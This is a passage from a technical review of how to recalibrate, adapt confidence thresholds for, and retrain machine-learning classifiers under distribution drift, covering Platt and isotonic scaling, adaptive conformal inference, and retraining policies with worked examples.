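The second parameter matters for the drifted document classifier. In the lower band, the average score is 0.94 and 82% of answers are right. In the upper band, the average score is 0.985 and 98% of answers are right. If there were only two categories, a temperature of 1.8 would correct the lower band but reduce the upper band's average score to 0.91. Platt scaling with *a* = 1.66 and *b* = −3.04 fits both bands.

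**Isotonic regression** assumes no particular curve. It looks for the function *f* that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i-f(s_i)\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to } f(s)\le f(s')\text{ whenever } s\le s'$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The standard algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order. If four equal groups have accuracies of 80%, 90%, 85% and 95%, it merges the middle two and gives both 87.5%.

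Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). In a small window, the highest-scoring group may contain no errors by chance, and every later case in that score range then gets a probability of 1.

No single method is best in every case. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the most effective on most of their neural-network tasks. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared the three methods on a benchmark of customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression did best for four of the five models, and temperature scaling failed because the models' scores clustered around two values. With only a few hundred recent labels, an operator can probably fit only one or two parameters safely.

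### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

If a map *g* is strictly increasing, then $s_i\ge\tau$ exactly when $g(s_i)\ge g(\tau)$. A threshold of *g*(τ) on the new scale therefore accepts the same cases as τ on the old one. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, which remove some possible thresholds, but it never reverses the order of two cases.

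Temperature scaling keeps cases in the same order of confidence when there are two categories, but with more the order can change, because the new confidence depends on all the probabilities. Suppose one letter has a top probability of 0.92 and eight rival categories at 0.01 each, and another has 0.90 and a single rival at 0.10. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.55 and the second only to 0.75. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a large change in confidence among choices with eleven or more options. The median was 0.999 before scaling, and afterwards the middle 80% of cases were spread between 0.41 and 0.93. The new order may be better or worse than the old one, since the temperature is fitted to give good probabilities, not a good ranking.

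A more deliberate way to reorder cases is to use information in the calibration map that the score lacks. *CaliPPer* (2026), which recalibrates predictions of molecular binding, makes the two Platt parameters depend on a distance measured for each case.

The warranty letters show what happens without such information. After the move to the repairs department, the model accepts 3,000 documents a day with scores of at least 0.99, of which 120 (4%) are wrong. It accepts another 1,250 with scores between 0.98 and 0.99, of which 25 (2%) are wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 would increase the error rate from 3.4% to 4%. Platt scaling with a positive *a* would leave the warranty letters at the top of the ranking, and isotonic regression would give both bands the same score.

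### The no-inversion condition

Doku proves that *A*(*t*), the accuracy among cases with confidence of at least *t*, never falls as the threshold *t* rises if and only if there are "no inversion zones". This condition means that for any two levels *a* < *b*, the cases with confidence from *a* up to *b* are no more accurate on average than those at *b* or above.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let *w* be the share of the cases accepted at *a* that the system would also accept at *b*, and let *B* be the accuracy of the cases in between. Then

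$$A(a)=w\,A(b)+(1-w)\,B$$

This average exceeds *A*(*b*), so that raising the threshold from *a* to *b* lowers accuracy, exactly when *B* is greater than *A*(*b*) and there are cases in between. For the warranty letters, *B* is 98% and *A*(0.99) is 96%.

Doku admits that the theorem nearly restates what confidence ought to mean, and says its value is in the check it suggests. The check sorts held-back cases into bands by confidence and looks for any band that is less accurate than the one below it. The 10,000 hospital encounters passed, with accuracy in the five bands rising from 23% to 36%, 65%, 86% and 94%.

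An inversion can also come from a badly built score. Doku found one with a hand-tuned score on online advertising records from Criteo. In the low tier, 9.3% of sessions led to a purchase or other conversion, compared with only 6.9% in the middle tier. A logistic regression on the same features removed the inversion, with conversion rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% from the low tier to the high one. Two sets of shopping records showed no inversion either. These three tests are weaker evidence than the hospital one because they show that a score can rank likely buyers, not that it can rank a model's predictions by how likely they are to be right.

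### A test of adaptive recalibration

Doku also tested whether regular recalibration keeps a confidence threshold useful under drift. The procedure has three steps:

1. On a recent window, estimate the accuracy in each confidence band.
2. Look for inversions, and merge any inverted bands into a single tier in which the system doesn't act.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest confidence level where the estimated accuracy exceeds the target.

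The third step is stricter than the firm's rule, because it applies the target to each band and not to all accepted cases together.

The data were again the film ratings from the recommendation website MovieLens. Doku divided 20,000 later ratings into four consecutive blocks of 5,000 and kept the model fixed. The model's confidence in a prediction was the number of earlier ratings by that user or of that film, whichever was smaller. From the second block on, the adaptive version recalibrated on the previous block. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the rating error, and the number of violations, which are steps where withholding more predictions made the error worse.

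| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Mean or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, nothing withheld | 1.030 | 1.015 | 1.016 | 1.047 | 1.027 |
| RMSE, static, 15% withheld | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.020 | 1.040 | 1.028 |
| RMSE, adaptive, 15% withheld | 1.042 | 1.025 | 1.020 | 1.040 | 1.032 |
| Violations, static | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Violations, adaptive | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Doku's conclusion that recalibration doesn't help is fair. Over blocks 2 to 4, recalibrating on recent data made practically no difference. The adaptive version had a mean RMSE of 1.028 and 9 violations, and the static version had 1.029 and 10. Doku also concludes that recalibration was slightly worse on average, but that difference comes entirely from block 1, which had no earlier block to recalibrate on. According to the paper's description, both versions should have used the same static mapping in block 1,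 yet their results differ, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The choice of measure made a null result likely. Both versions withheld 15% of predictions, so moving the threshold couldn't change which ones were withheld unless the order of the cases also changed. The experiment therefore tested whether recalibration repairs the ranking. It didn't test whether resetting the threshold would bring the error rate back to a target, which is what the firm wants from it. In the static version, withholding the 15% of predictions with the lowest counts was on average no better than withholding none, so the counts were a weak basis for recalibration.

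Doku's explanation is that rating counts measure how much data the model has, while drift depends on whose tastes have changed. When the test users were instead absent from the training data, so that lack of data was the main problem, withholding a quarter of the predictions by count cut the RMSE from 1.057 to 1.012, with no violations.

### Changing the confidence signal

Other signals ranked the later ratings better than counts did:

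| Confidence signal | RMSE, nothing withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld | Violations in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 |
| Time since last ratings and rating pace | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 2 |
| Counts and timing, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 | 4 |
| Predicted size of error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1 |
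| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 |

Disagreement among the five models did best, but it requires training and running all five. Adding counts to the timing features gave worse results than using timing alone. In a related model that combined the two, counts had the most influence, so the score stayed high for users with long histories even if their tastes had changed. All of this evidence on drift comes from one dataset, as Doku acknowledges.

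Instead of using confidence, some systems train a second model to recognise "exceptional" cases, on which the first model is likely to make a large error. Doku labelled the 5% of training ratings with the largest errors as exceptions and trained a classifier to predict them. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on the later ratings. It fell similarly for unseen users (0.71 to 0.61) and unseen films (0.70 to 0.61). The share of ratings with errors large enough to count as exceptions rose from 5% to between 14% and 16%.

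Doku attributes the decline to the shift, but some of it would probably have happened without the shift. The rating model was fitted to the training ratings, so its errors on them were smaller than on any new data, and perhaps of a different kind. Held-back ratings from the training period would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include any.

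## Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Online methods don't need a fixed window of labelled cases. After each outcome, they move one setting slightly up or down depending on whether the last answer was wrong. Most of the theory is about systems that output sets of answers, and it only partly applies to a system that acts or abstains.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. It needs a misfit score that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer. The operator calculates this score for the correct answer in each past labelled case and finds the cut-off that 90% of the scores stay within. For a new case, the set contains every answer within the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85 for the document classifier, the set contains every category with a probability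 of at least 0.15, which may mean one category for a clear letter and three for a vague one. If the new and past cases are exchangeable (every ordering of them is equally likely), the set contains the correct answer about 90% of the time. This share is the set coverage, which differs from the share of cases on which a system acts. Drift breaks exchangeability, so the 90% is no longer reliable.

### Adaptive conformal inference

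Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the sets but let the error level behind them move. The target error rate is α, and the level in use at step *t* is $\alpha_t$, so the cut-off is the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past misfits stay within. After each outcome,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

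Adding up the first *T* updates gives the guarantee, because all the levels in between cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The right side shrinks as *T* grows, provided that the level can't run away. If it falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

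$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

For a target of 10%, a starting level of 10% and a step of 0.01, the bound is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points, after 1,000 outcomes and 0.91 points after 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on the data or the model, so it holds under any kind of drift.

The 9.1-point figure applies only when the sets miss too rarely, which is harmless. The miss rate can end up too high only if the level finishes below its starting point of 10%, and the level can fall no lower than about −1%. The miss rate after 1,000 outcomes is therefore at most about 1.1 points over the target.

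Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility (the squared daily return), using a forecasting model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days. Over windows of 500 days, a version with a fixed level strayed far from 90% set coverage, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined. However, a 500-day average can obscure short failures, since a month in which every set missed would lower coverage by less than four points.

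### What the bound doesn't promise

The bound applies to an average over time, so it allows stretches with many misses. If a sudden change makes every set miss, the level takes 12 misses to fall from 10% to below 0, or 56 if it had climbed to 50% during an easy period.

The average also combines all cases. If a tenth of the documents are faxes, the sets could contain the right category for only half of the faxes and 94% of the other documents, and overall coverage would still be about 90%.

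The sets don't have to be useful either. A program that ignored its input could output every category nine times and an empty set the tenth time, and it would miss exactly 10% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference behaves much like this if the step is far too large. With a step of 10, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. From a level of 0.1, one hit raises it to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. The level then drops to −7.9, and the next eight sets contain every category. The method produces only one ordinary set in each cycle of ten cases, yet its bound after 1,000 outcomes is 0.11 points, compared with 9.1 points for a sensible step.

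Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method may reach its target by swinging between levels that are too high and too low, so that the errors cancel, without ever finding the right level. An operator therefore has to check the size of the prediction sets as well as the miss rate.

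### Fixed, decaying and reset steps

A small step adapts slowly to drift, while a large one makes the size of the prediction sets fluctuate. In the 2021 paper, Gibbs and Candès bound the error at a single moment under extra assumptions. The step that minimises this bound is proportional to the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves, a speed operators rarely know. They used a step of 0.005 because it kept the levels fairly steady and still followed the shifts in their data.

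*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the cut-off never settles if the step is fixed, even when nothing drifts. The method updates the cut-off on the misfit score directly, adding $\eta_t(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$ after each outcome. If the step $\eta_t$ is constant and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next set contains the correct answer will reach both 0 and 1 infinitely often. This is because a run of chance misses eventually pushes the cut-off to the top of its range, and a run of hits eventually takes it to the bottom. The theorem doesn't give the frequency of these extremes, which could be very rare with a small step.

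If the step shrinks at a suitable rate, such as $t^{-0.6}$, the cut-off converges to the right value on stable data, but the guarantee is weaker when the data aren't stable. For misfit scores between 0 and 1, the bound after 10,000 outcomes is 5 points with this decaying step and 0.21 points with a fixed step of 0.05. By then the decaying step is 0.004, so raising the cut-off by 0.1 takes at least 28 misses, compared with three for the fixed step.

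Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two rules on electricity demand in New South Wales and on shuffled ImageNet photographs, with a target miss rate of 10%. Set coverage at each moment, which they estimated from held-back data, stayed close to 90% with the decaying step and oscillated with the fixed one. But the fixed step looked better in a rolling average over 1,000 cases, because after a few chance misses it produces a very wide set that is certain to contain the correct answer. An operator who monitored only the rolling miss rate would therefore pick the wrong rule. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than the electricity one, because the paper defines the misfit for ImageNet as 1 minus the network's highest probability, which doesn't depend on the correct label. That test shows how steadily each rule tracks a number, but it provides little evidence about sets of labels.

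A compromise is to let the step decay and reset it when the distribution seems to have changed. The version in the same paper resets the step after 10 misses in a row or 30 hits in a row. At a 10% miss rate, 10 chance misses in a row are practically impossible, but 30 hits in a row occur about once in 226 outcomes even on stable data. The paper's bound for changing steps shrinks to zero only if resets become rarer relative to the number of outcomes, so chance resets at a constant rate keep it from doing so.

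### Tuning the step automatically

Dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), from a 2023 paper by Gibbs and Candès, runs several copies of the update at once, each with its own step size. After each outcome, it finds $\beta_t$, the level at which the set would only just have contained the correct answer, and assigns each copy a loss based on the gap between its level and $\beta_t$. With a target of 10%, a level 0.2 above $\beta_t$ (a miss) gets a loss of 0.18, and a level 0.2 below it (an unnecessarily large set) gets a loss of 0.02. The method gives more weight to copies with low recent losses and picks the next level from the copies at random, in proportion to their weights. It also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all copies, so that one that did badly in a calm period can regain weight quickly after a shift. An earlier method, AgACI, by Zaffran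 and colleagues, counts all past losses about equally, so it can settle on the best step size when drift is steady but may react late to a sudden change.

Automatic tuning did worst in the broadest comparison, which Angelopoulos and colleagues ran on about 3,000 series from the M4 collection:

| Step rule | Set coverage (target 90%) | Squared error of the cut-off, relative to the variance of the scores | Sets of unlimited width |
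|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.2% | 2.92 | 1.1% |
| Decaying | 90.0% | 2.37 | 0.7% |
| Decaying with resets | 88.5% | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 5.44 | 3.7% |

The developers of the decaying rules produced these figures, using their rivals' method as a baseline and averaging over very different series. Still, DtACI produced more than three times as many useless sets as a plain fixed step, so automatic tuning isn't a safe default. The resets gave the steadiest cut-off but fell 1.5 points short of the target.

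### Correcting old residuals

All these rules adjust how cautious the sets are, but the past errors they compare against may be out of date. In regression, the misfit is usually the residual, the gap between the prediction and the true value. A model that keeps learning after a shift soon makes smaller errors, but the list of residuals still contains the large ones from just after the shift, so the sets stay too wide.

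Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute the whole list whenever a new case arrives. For each recent case, they ask what error the current model would make if it had not trained on that case. Refitting the model for every case would be slow, but for kernel ridge regression and similar methods a formula gives the answer from a single fit:

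$$R_i=\left|\frac{Y_i-\hat f(X_i)}{1-S_{ii}}\right|$$

where $\hat f$ is the current model and $S_{ii}$ measures how strongly its prediction for case *i* depends on that case's own outcome.

They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 cases each, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the first 250 cases. In a linear problem with the ordinary update, the uncorrected version's sets had 95.5% coverage and an average width of 4.13, while the corrected version's had 90.5% coverage and an average width of 2.89, which is 30% narrower. In a non-linear problem, the correction made the sets 19% narrower. Switching between five update rules, including DtACI and AgACI, affected width much less than the correction did. In the linear problem, the average width ranged from 3.76 to 4.16 without the correction and from 2.72 to 3.04 with it.

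With a window of 250 cases, an update took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 1.0 without the correction. With 1,000 cases, it took 27 milliseconds, compared with 0.9. The formula doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks. The correction also does little for a system whose model stays fixed between updates, like the document classifier, because recalculating errors with the same model gives the same errors.

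### Outcomes that arrive late

The basic update assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when it arrives *d* steps after the prediction. (With *d* = 1, nothing changes.) The update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+d}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

With a delay of five steps, the level at step 6 depends only on step 1, the level at step 11 only on step 6, and so on, so these steps form a chain. Steps 2, 7 and 12 belong to another chain. The delayed method is therefore five ordinary ones that take turns, each using a fifth of the outcomes. The earlier proof applies to each chain separately. If all the chains start at the same level, the combined bound for a delay of *d* steps is *d* times the bound without delay.

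In the running example, a delay of ten steps raises the bound after 10,000 outcomes from 0.91 to 9.1 points. Much longer delays make the bound useless in practice. If the firm built a set for each of its 10,000 daily documents and learned the correct category two weeks later, the delay would be 140,000 steps, and the bound would take 38 years to fall to 9.1 points. The bound describes the worst case over every possible sequence of data, so real performance can be far better.

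El Halabi and Brandt propose that the effect of a delay depends in practice on its length relative to the memory of the process, which they define as the time over which the dependence between errors falls to about 37% of its initial strength. Feedback that is ten steps old is still useful if errors resemble one another for 100 steps, but worthless if they do so for only two.

To test this, they simulated sequences of forecast errors, typically 7,000 steps long, with a target miss rate of 10% and delays from 1 to 40 steps. They repeated each setting ten times. They scored the intervals by their width plus a penalty of 20 times the distance of each miss, so lower scores are better. Then they grouped the results first by delay and then by the ratio of delay to memory. If the ratio predicts performance, scores should vary less within the ratio groups than within the delay groups.

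| Simulated process | What persists over time | Reduction in scatter from using the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | The error itself | 79% |
| GARCH | The typical size of errors | 46% |
| Random switching of the variance | The current regime | 27% |
| Random switching of mean and variance | The current regime | 10% |
| Random switching of the mean | The current regime | 9% |

For the autoregressive process, in which each error is a fraction of the previous one plus noise, the ratio predicts the score well. Without extra delay, the most persistent process scored about 2.3, compared with about 4.15 for independent errors, although its set coverage was only 83% to 86%. Most of this advantage disappeared once the delay was as long as the memory. When the process jumped at random between two regimes, the ratio was a poor predictor of the overall score, probably because earlier errors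 give no sign that a jump is coming.

Sudden one-off shifts have no memory to measure, so the pair recorded how long set coverage took to recover. Longer delays generally made the drop deeper but didn't always make it last longer. After the mean error jumped by four standard deviations, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, probably because the best step size was larger at the longest delays. The pair chose the best step size for each setting after seeing the results, which an operator can't do. In all the simulations, the delay was also constant and every outcome eventually arrived, which isn't the case for chargebacks or misfiled letters.

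### From set coverage to selective error

A system that acts or abstains could use prediction sets by acting only when the set contains a single answer. Set coverage of 90% then only loosely limits the selective error rate. Of 10,000 sets a day, 1,000 omit the correct category. If 5,000 sets contain one category and all the misses are among them, the system is wrong on 20% of the documents it files. If the miss rate is α and the system acts on a share *c* of cases, the selective error rate can be as high as α/*c*. A stricter target lowers α, but it also enlarges the sets, so fewer contain a single category and *c* falls too.

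The obvious alternative is to apply the update to the confidence threshold itself, raising it after an error and lowering it after a correct answer:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

The operator has to decide what an abstention counts as. If it counts as "no error", the threshold drops a little after each one, and the earlier argument works. A threshold above 1 stops the system from acting, so it makes no errors and the threshold comes down again. But the average now covers all documents received, not just those the system files. With a target of 1.6%, the firm gets at most about 160 misfiled documents a day in the long run. That is a selective error rate of 2% if the system files 8,000 documents and 8% if it files only 2,000, and the number it files changes with the threshold.

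If the update skips abstentions, the average is over filed documents, but the threshold can get stuck. At its most cautious setting, the threshold accepts no documents, so there are no outcomes to bring it back down. Prediction sets avoid this problem because the most cautious set always contains the correct answer, which makes the next set smaller.

The warranty letters show how a system could end up there. After their move, the error rate was 3.4% at a threshold of 0.98 and 4% at 0.99. With a target of 2%, the system makes about 60 more errors a day than the target allows. Each excess error raises the threshold by 0.0001 (a small step, because the scores cluster near 1), so the threshold climbs from 0.98 to 0.99 in under two days. The error rate is now higher, and the threshold keeps rising. If the warranty letters have the highest scores, it rises until the system files nothing.

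Prediction sets avoid this trap because a larger set contains everything a smaller one did, so enlarging the set can never turn a hit into a miss. Raising the threshold can't create new errors either, but it can remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. The sum still limits the system to about 200 errors above the target as the threshold rises from 0.98 to 1, where the system shuts itself off. Capping the threshold at 0.99 would keep it running, but at an error rate of 4%.

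A firm that mainly cares about the number of misfiled documents could reasonably use the version that counts abstentions as "no error" and also track coverage, but one that has promised a certain accuracy on the documents it files still needs a certified threshold. Both firms need labels for documents that score above the threshold.

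## Deciding whether to recalibrate, retrain or wait

Resetting the threshold, in one step or after every outcome, leaves the old model in place. That may be enough, depending on the costs of errors, reviews and a new model. In the document example, raising the threshold to 0.97 after the shift avoids 450 errors a day but adds 2,500 reviews, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a review.

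Suppose an error costs as much as ten reviews:

| | Errors a day | Reviews a day | Daily cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 160 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Wait | 560 | 2,000 | 7,600 |
| Recalibrate | 110 | 4,500 | 5,600 |
| Retrain, with full recovery | 160 | 2,000 | 3,600 |

Recalibrating saves the equivalent of 2,000 reviews a day, and retraining might save another 2,000. If labelling, computing and testing cost as much as 40,000 reviews, the new model recovers its cost in 20 days, or in 40 if it recovers only half of the remaining loss. If the shift comes from an advertising campaign that ends in two weeks, the firm should recalibrate and keep the old model. If an error costs only as much as four reviews, recalibrating costs the equivalent of 4,940 reviews a day and waiting costs 4,240, so the firm should wait unless it has promised a 2% error rate.

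### What a labelled sample can show

An audit sample taken after the alarm narrows the choice. If accuracy still rises with the score, and some threshold gives nearly the old coverage at the error limit, recalibration is enough. If the highest-scoring band is less accurate than the one below it, as with the warranty letters, the model needs retraining. The drifted document classifier falls between these cases, because its accuracy still rises with the score but its coverage at a 2% error rate has fallen from 80% to 55%.

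Retraining may not recover lost coverage, because the new cases may simply be harder. For example, no model can file an illegible fax correctly. The firm can check by training a candidate model on part of the recent sample and measuring its coverage at 2% error on the rest.

Waiting is the right choice when there are too few recent cases to learn from or when the drift is harmless. Dasari (2026) found an example of harmless drift while choosing datasets for *When to Retrain*, a study of retraining. In a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions, 190 of the 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later parts, but performance didn't consistently get worse. An operator who retrained whenever the inputs changed would have paid for a new model and gained little from it.

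### A rule based on inputs and performance

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) automate this decision with a rule they call drift-triggered reliability control. Once a year, a program compares the new inputs with those of recent years (typically the last three). It averages the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over the numerical features and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure, over the categorical ones. The mean of these two averages is the drift signal. The program also checks whether the model's calibration error is above one alarm level and whether its AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks borrowers who defaulted above those who repaid, is below another.

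| Drift in the inputs | Calibration alarm | AUC alarm only | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Moderate | Recalibrate | Wait | Wait |
| Severe | Retrain and recalibrate | Retrain and recalibrate | Retrain |

The rule's weakness is that it checks the inputs first. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the drift signal is low and the program waits, even if labelled outcomes show that the AUC has collapsed. Under moderate drift, if the model no longer ranks cases well, the program at most recalibrates, which can't repair the ranking. Under severe drift, it retrains even when both performance measures are fine. An operator who already has the labels could use them to decide whether to act, and use the input signal to look for the cause.

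Rahman and Tabassum tested the rule on 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on the loans from before 2010, then evaluated it on each year from 2010 to 2018. They compared four policies: never updating the model, fitting a new isotonic map every year on the previous year's loans, retraining every year on the previous three years' loans, and following the rule. They set the cost of a retraining at 5 units and the cost of a recalibration at 1.

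Besides the averages, they measured volatility, the mean change from one year to the next in AUC ($A_t$) and calibration error ($C_t$):

$$V=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(|A_t-A_{t-1}|+|C_t-C_{t-1}|\bigr)$$

Downside volatility counts only the years in which reliability got worse.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
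| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 45 |
| Follow the rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 12 |

The rule triggered one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. This achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from annual retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. However, it improved calibration only slightly, with a mean error of 0.032 compared with 0.035 without updates.

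Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made it vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible map fitted to one year of data overfits noise. But each year has over 100,000 loans on average, so a time lag seems at least as likely an explanation. Each map corrects last year's errors, and if the default rate moves the other way this year, the correction makes this year's errors larger.

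Low volatility matters to a lender whose risk committee has to approve every change of cut-off, but it is a poor goal by itself, because a model that is equally bad every year has no volatility. For example, Rahman and Tabassum preferred a version of the rule with one extra recalibration because its overall volatility was 18% lower. The version without it had the same AUC and downside volatility, and a lower calibration error (0.026 against 0.032).

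The volatility results are also weak evidence. The 95% intervals for the rule (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) overlap heavily. The interval for never updating, 0.033 to 0.078, doesn't contain the measured value of 0.032. This is probably because the calculation redraws the nine years at random, which puts distant years side by side and exaggerates the changes between them.

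The choice of settings also favoured the rule. Rahman and Tabassum took the candidate drift levels from the nine test years, tried 69 combinations (23 of which behaved differently from one another), and kept the one with the lowest volatility at a cost of 15 or less. A lender in 2010 couldn't have chosen settings this way. The paper also reports the chosen levels as three slightly different pairs of values. The total cost of 12 is right only if it includes 5 for the initial training, since one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7. The comparison with 45 for nine yearly retrainings still seems fair, because the first of those is the initial training, but never updating would then have a cost of 5.

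### Periodic and triggered retraining on equal budgets

Rahman and Tabassum trained nine models under yearly retraining and two under the rule, counting the initial model. Dasari instead gave every policy the same budget of up to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream, in a study of 3,933 simulated runs. The periodic policy spaced its retrainings evenly, a second policy retrained when the recent error rate rose above a limit, and a third retrained when ADWIN raised an alarm on the errors. A control never retrained.

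A new model took effect only after a delay for training and deployment, during which the old one stayed in use and no other retraining could start. The main delays were 11, 105 and 520 cases, with extra runs at 3 and 2,050. The artificial streams had 10,000 cases, with drift starting halfway. The drift was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the correct rule switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 cases from network traffic and loan records and added the same drift patterns.

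In half of the design, the model stayed frozen between retrainings. Accuracy after the start of the drift on the artificial streams was then:

| Policy, frozen model | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-triggered | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN-triggered | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining beat both triggers by 9 to 16 percentage points under abrupt and gradual drift, and these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Under recurring drift, the error trigger led by about four points, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The pattern was the same for network traffic, with 88.4% for periodic retraining after abrupt drift and 61.8% for ADWIN. However, Dasari had only three different streams for each of the two real datasets,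 too few for a reliable significance test.

In the other half, the model also took a small learning step after every labelled case, and the choice of policy made little difference. On the artificial streams, never retraining scored 77.4% and the three policies scored 77.1% or 77.2%. Dasari counted a difference between policies as practically important if it was more than two points and had at least a moderate effect size. None of the 54 comparisons met that standard, whereas 44 of 54 did with frozen models. The per-case updates raised scores on the artificial streams more than any retraining policy did, as even periodic retraining of a frozen model averaged only 65.8%.

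### Why the triggers did badly

The error trigger wasted its retraining budget on noise. Dasari set it to fire when more than 27% of the last 200 answers were wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. Chance alone typically moves the error rate in a sample of 200 by about three points either way, so a stream without drift is above the limit about one-eighth of the time. At the shortest of the main delays, the trigger used up its budget (11.7 retrainings on average) before the drift began. After abrupt drift, it was right on 49.3% of cases, about the same as never retraining.

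ADWIN had the opposite problem. Dasari ran it with a window of 500 cases and δ = 0.002. By the formula given earlier, the error rates in the two halves of the window must differ by about 17 percentage points to trigger an alarm. A sudden rise in the error rate from 25% to 50% is large enough, but if the same rise takes 1,000 cases, the halves never differ by much more than six points. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget, even with a frozen model whose errors were clearly increasing.

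Because retrainings could not overlap, the policies also could not always use their full retraining budget. With 20 retrainings planned, one every 500 cases, a delay of 520 cases made periodic retraining skip every other one. ADWIN used only 23% of its budget at that delay.

The same blocking helped the error trigger. With the longest of the three main delays, the trigger could no longer use up all its retrainings before the drift, and its accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. Periodic retraining scored about 70% at every delay, so the error trigger, once slowed down, did no worse than the schedule. Much of its average deficit therefore comes from having no minimum wait between retrainings. An operator can easily add one, and the controller of Lamaakal and colleagues already includes it.

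The set-up also helped scheduled retraining. Every stream had drift, and on the artificial streams of 10,000 cases, even five evenly spaced retrainings were never more than 2,000 cases apart. In a stream of 100,000 cases with a single change, the same number of retrainings could leave the old model in use for up to 20,000 cases after the change. Dasari also discarded datasets in which drift did no clear harm, such as the fraud data, where a schedule would use all its retrainings for little benefit.

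The model was a simple linear classifier, and every label arrived immediately after the prediction. Dasari expects late labels to hurt the triggers further but did not test this. Late labels would also leave scheduled retraining with older data, so it is hard to predict how much they would change the comparison.

### Triggered retraining of malware classifiers

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of triggers in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They used 23,190 malicious Android programs from five families, dated from 2005 to 2020. Classifiers had to tell one family from another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The researchers sorted each family by date into batches of 50, with 30 programs for training and 20 for testing.

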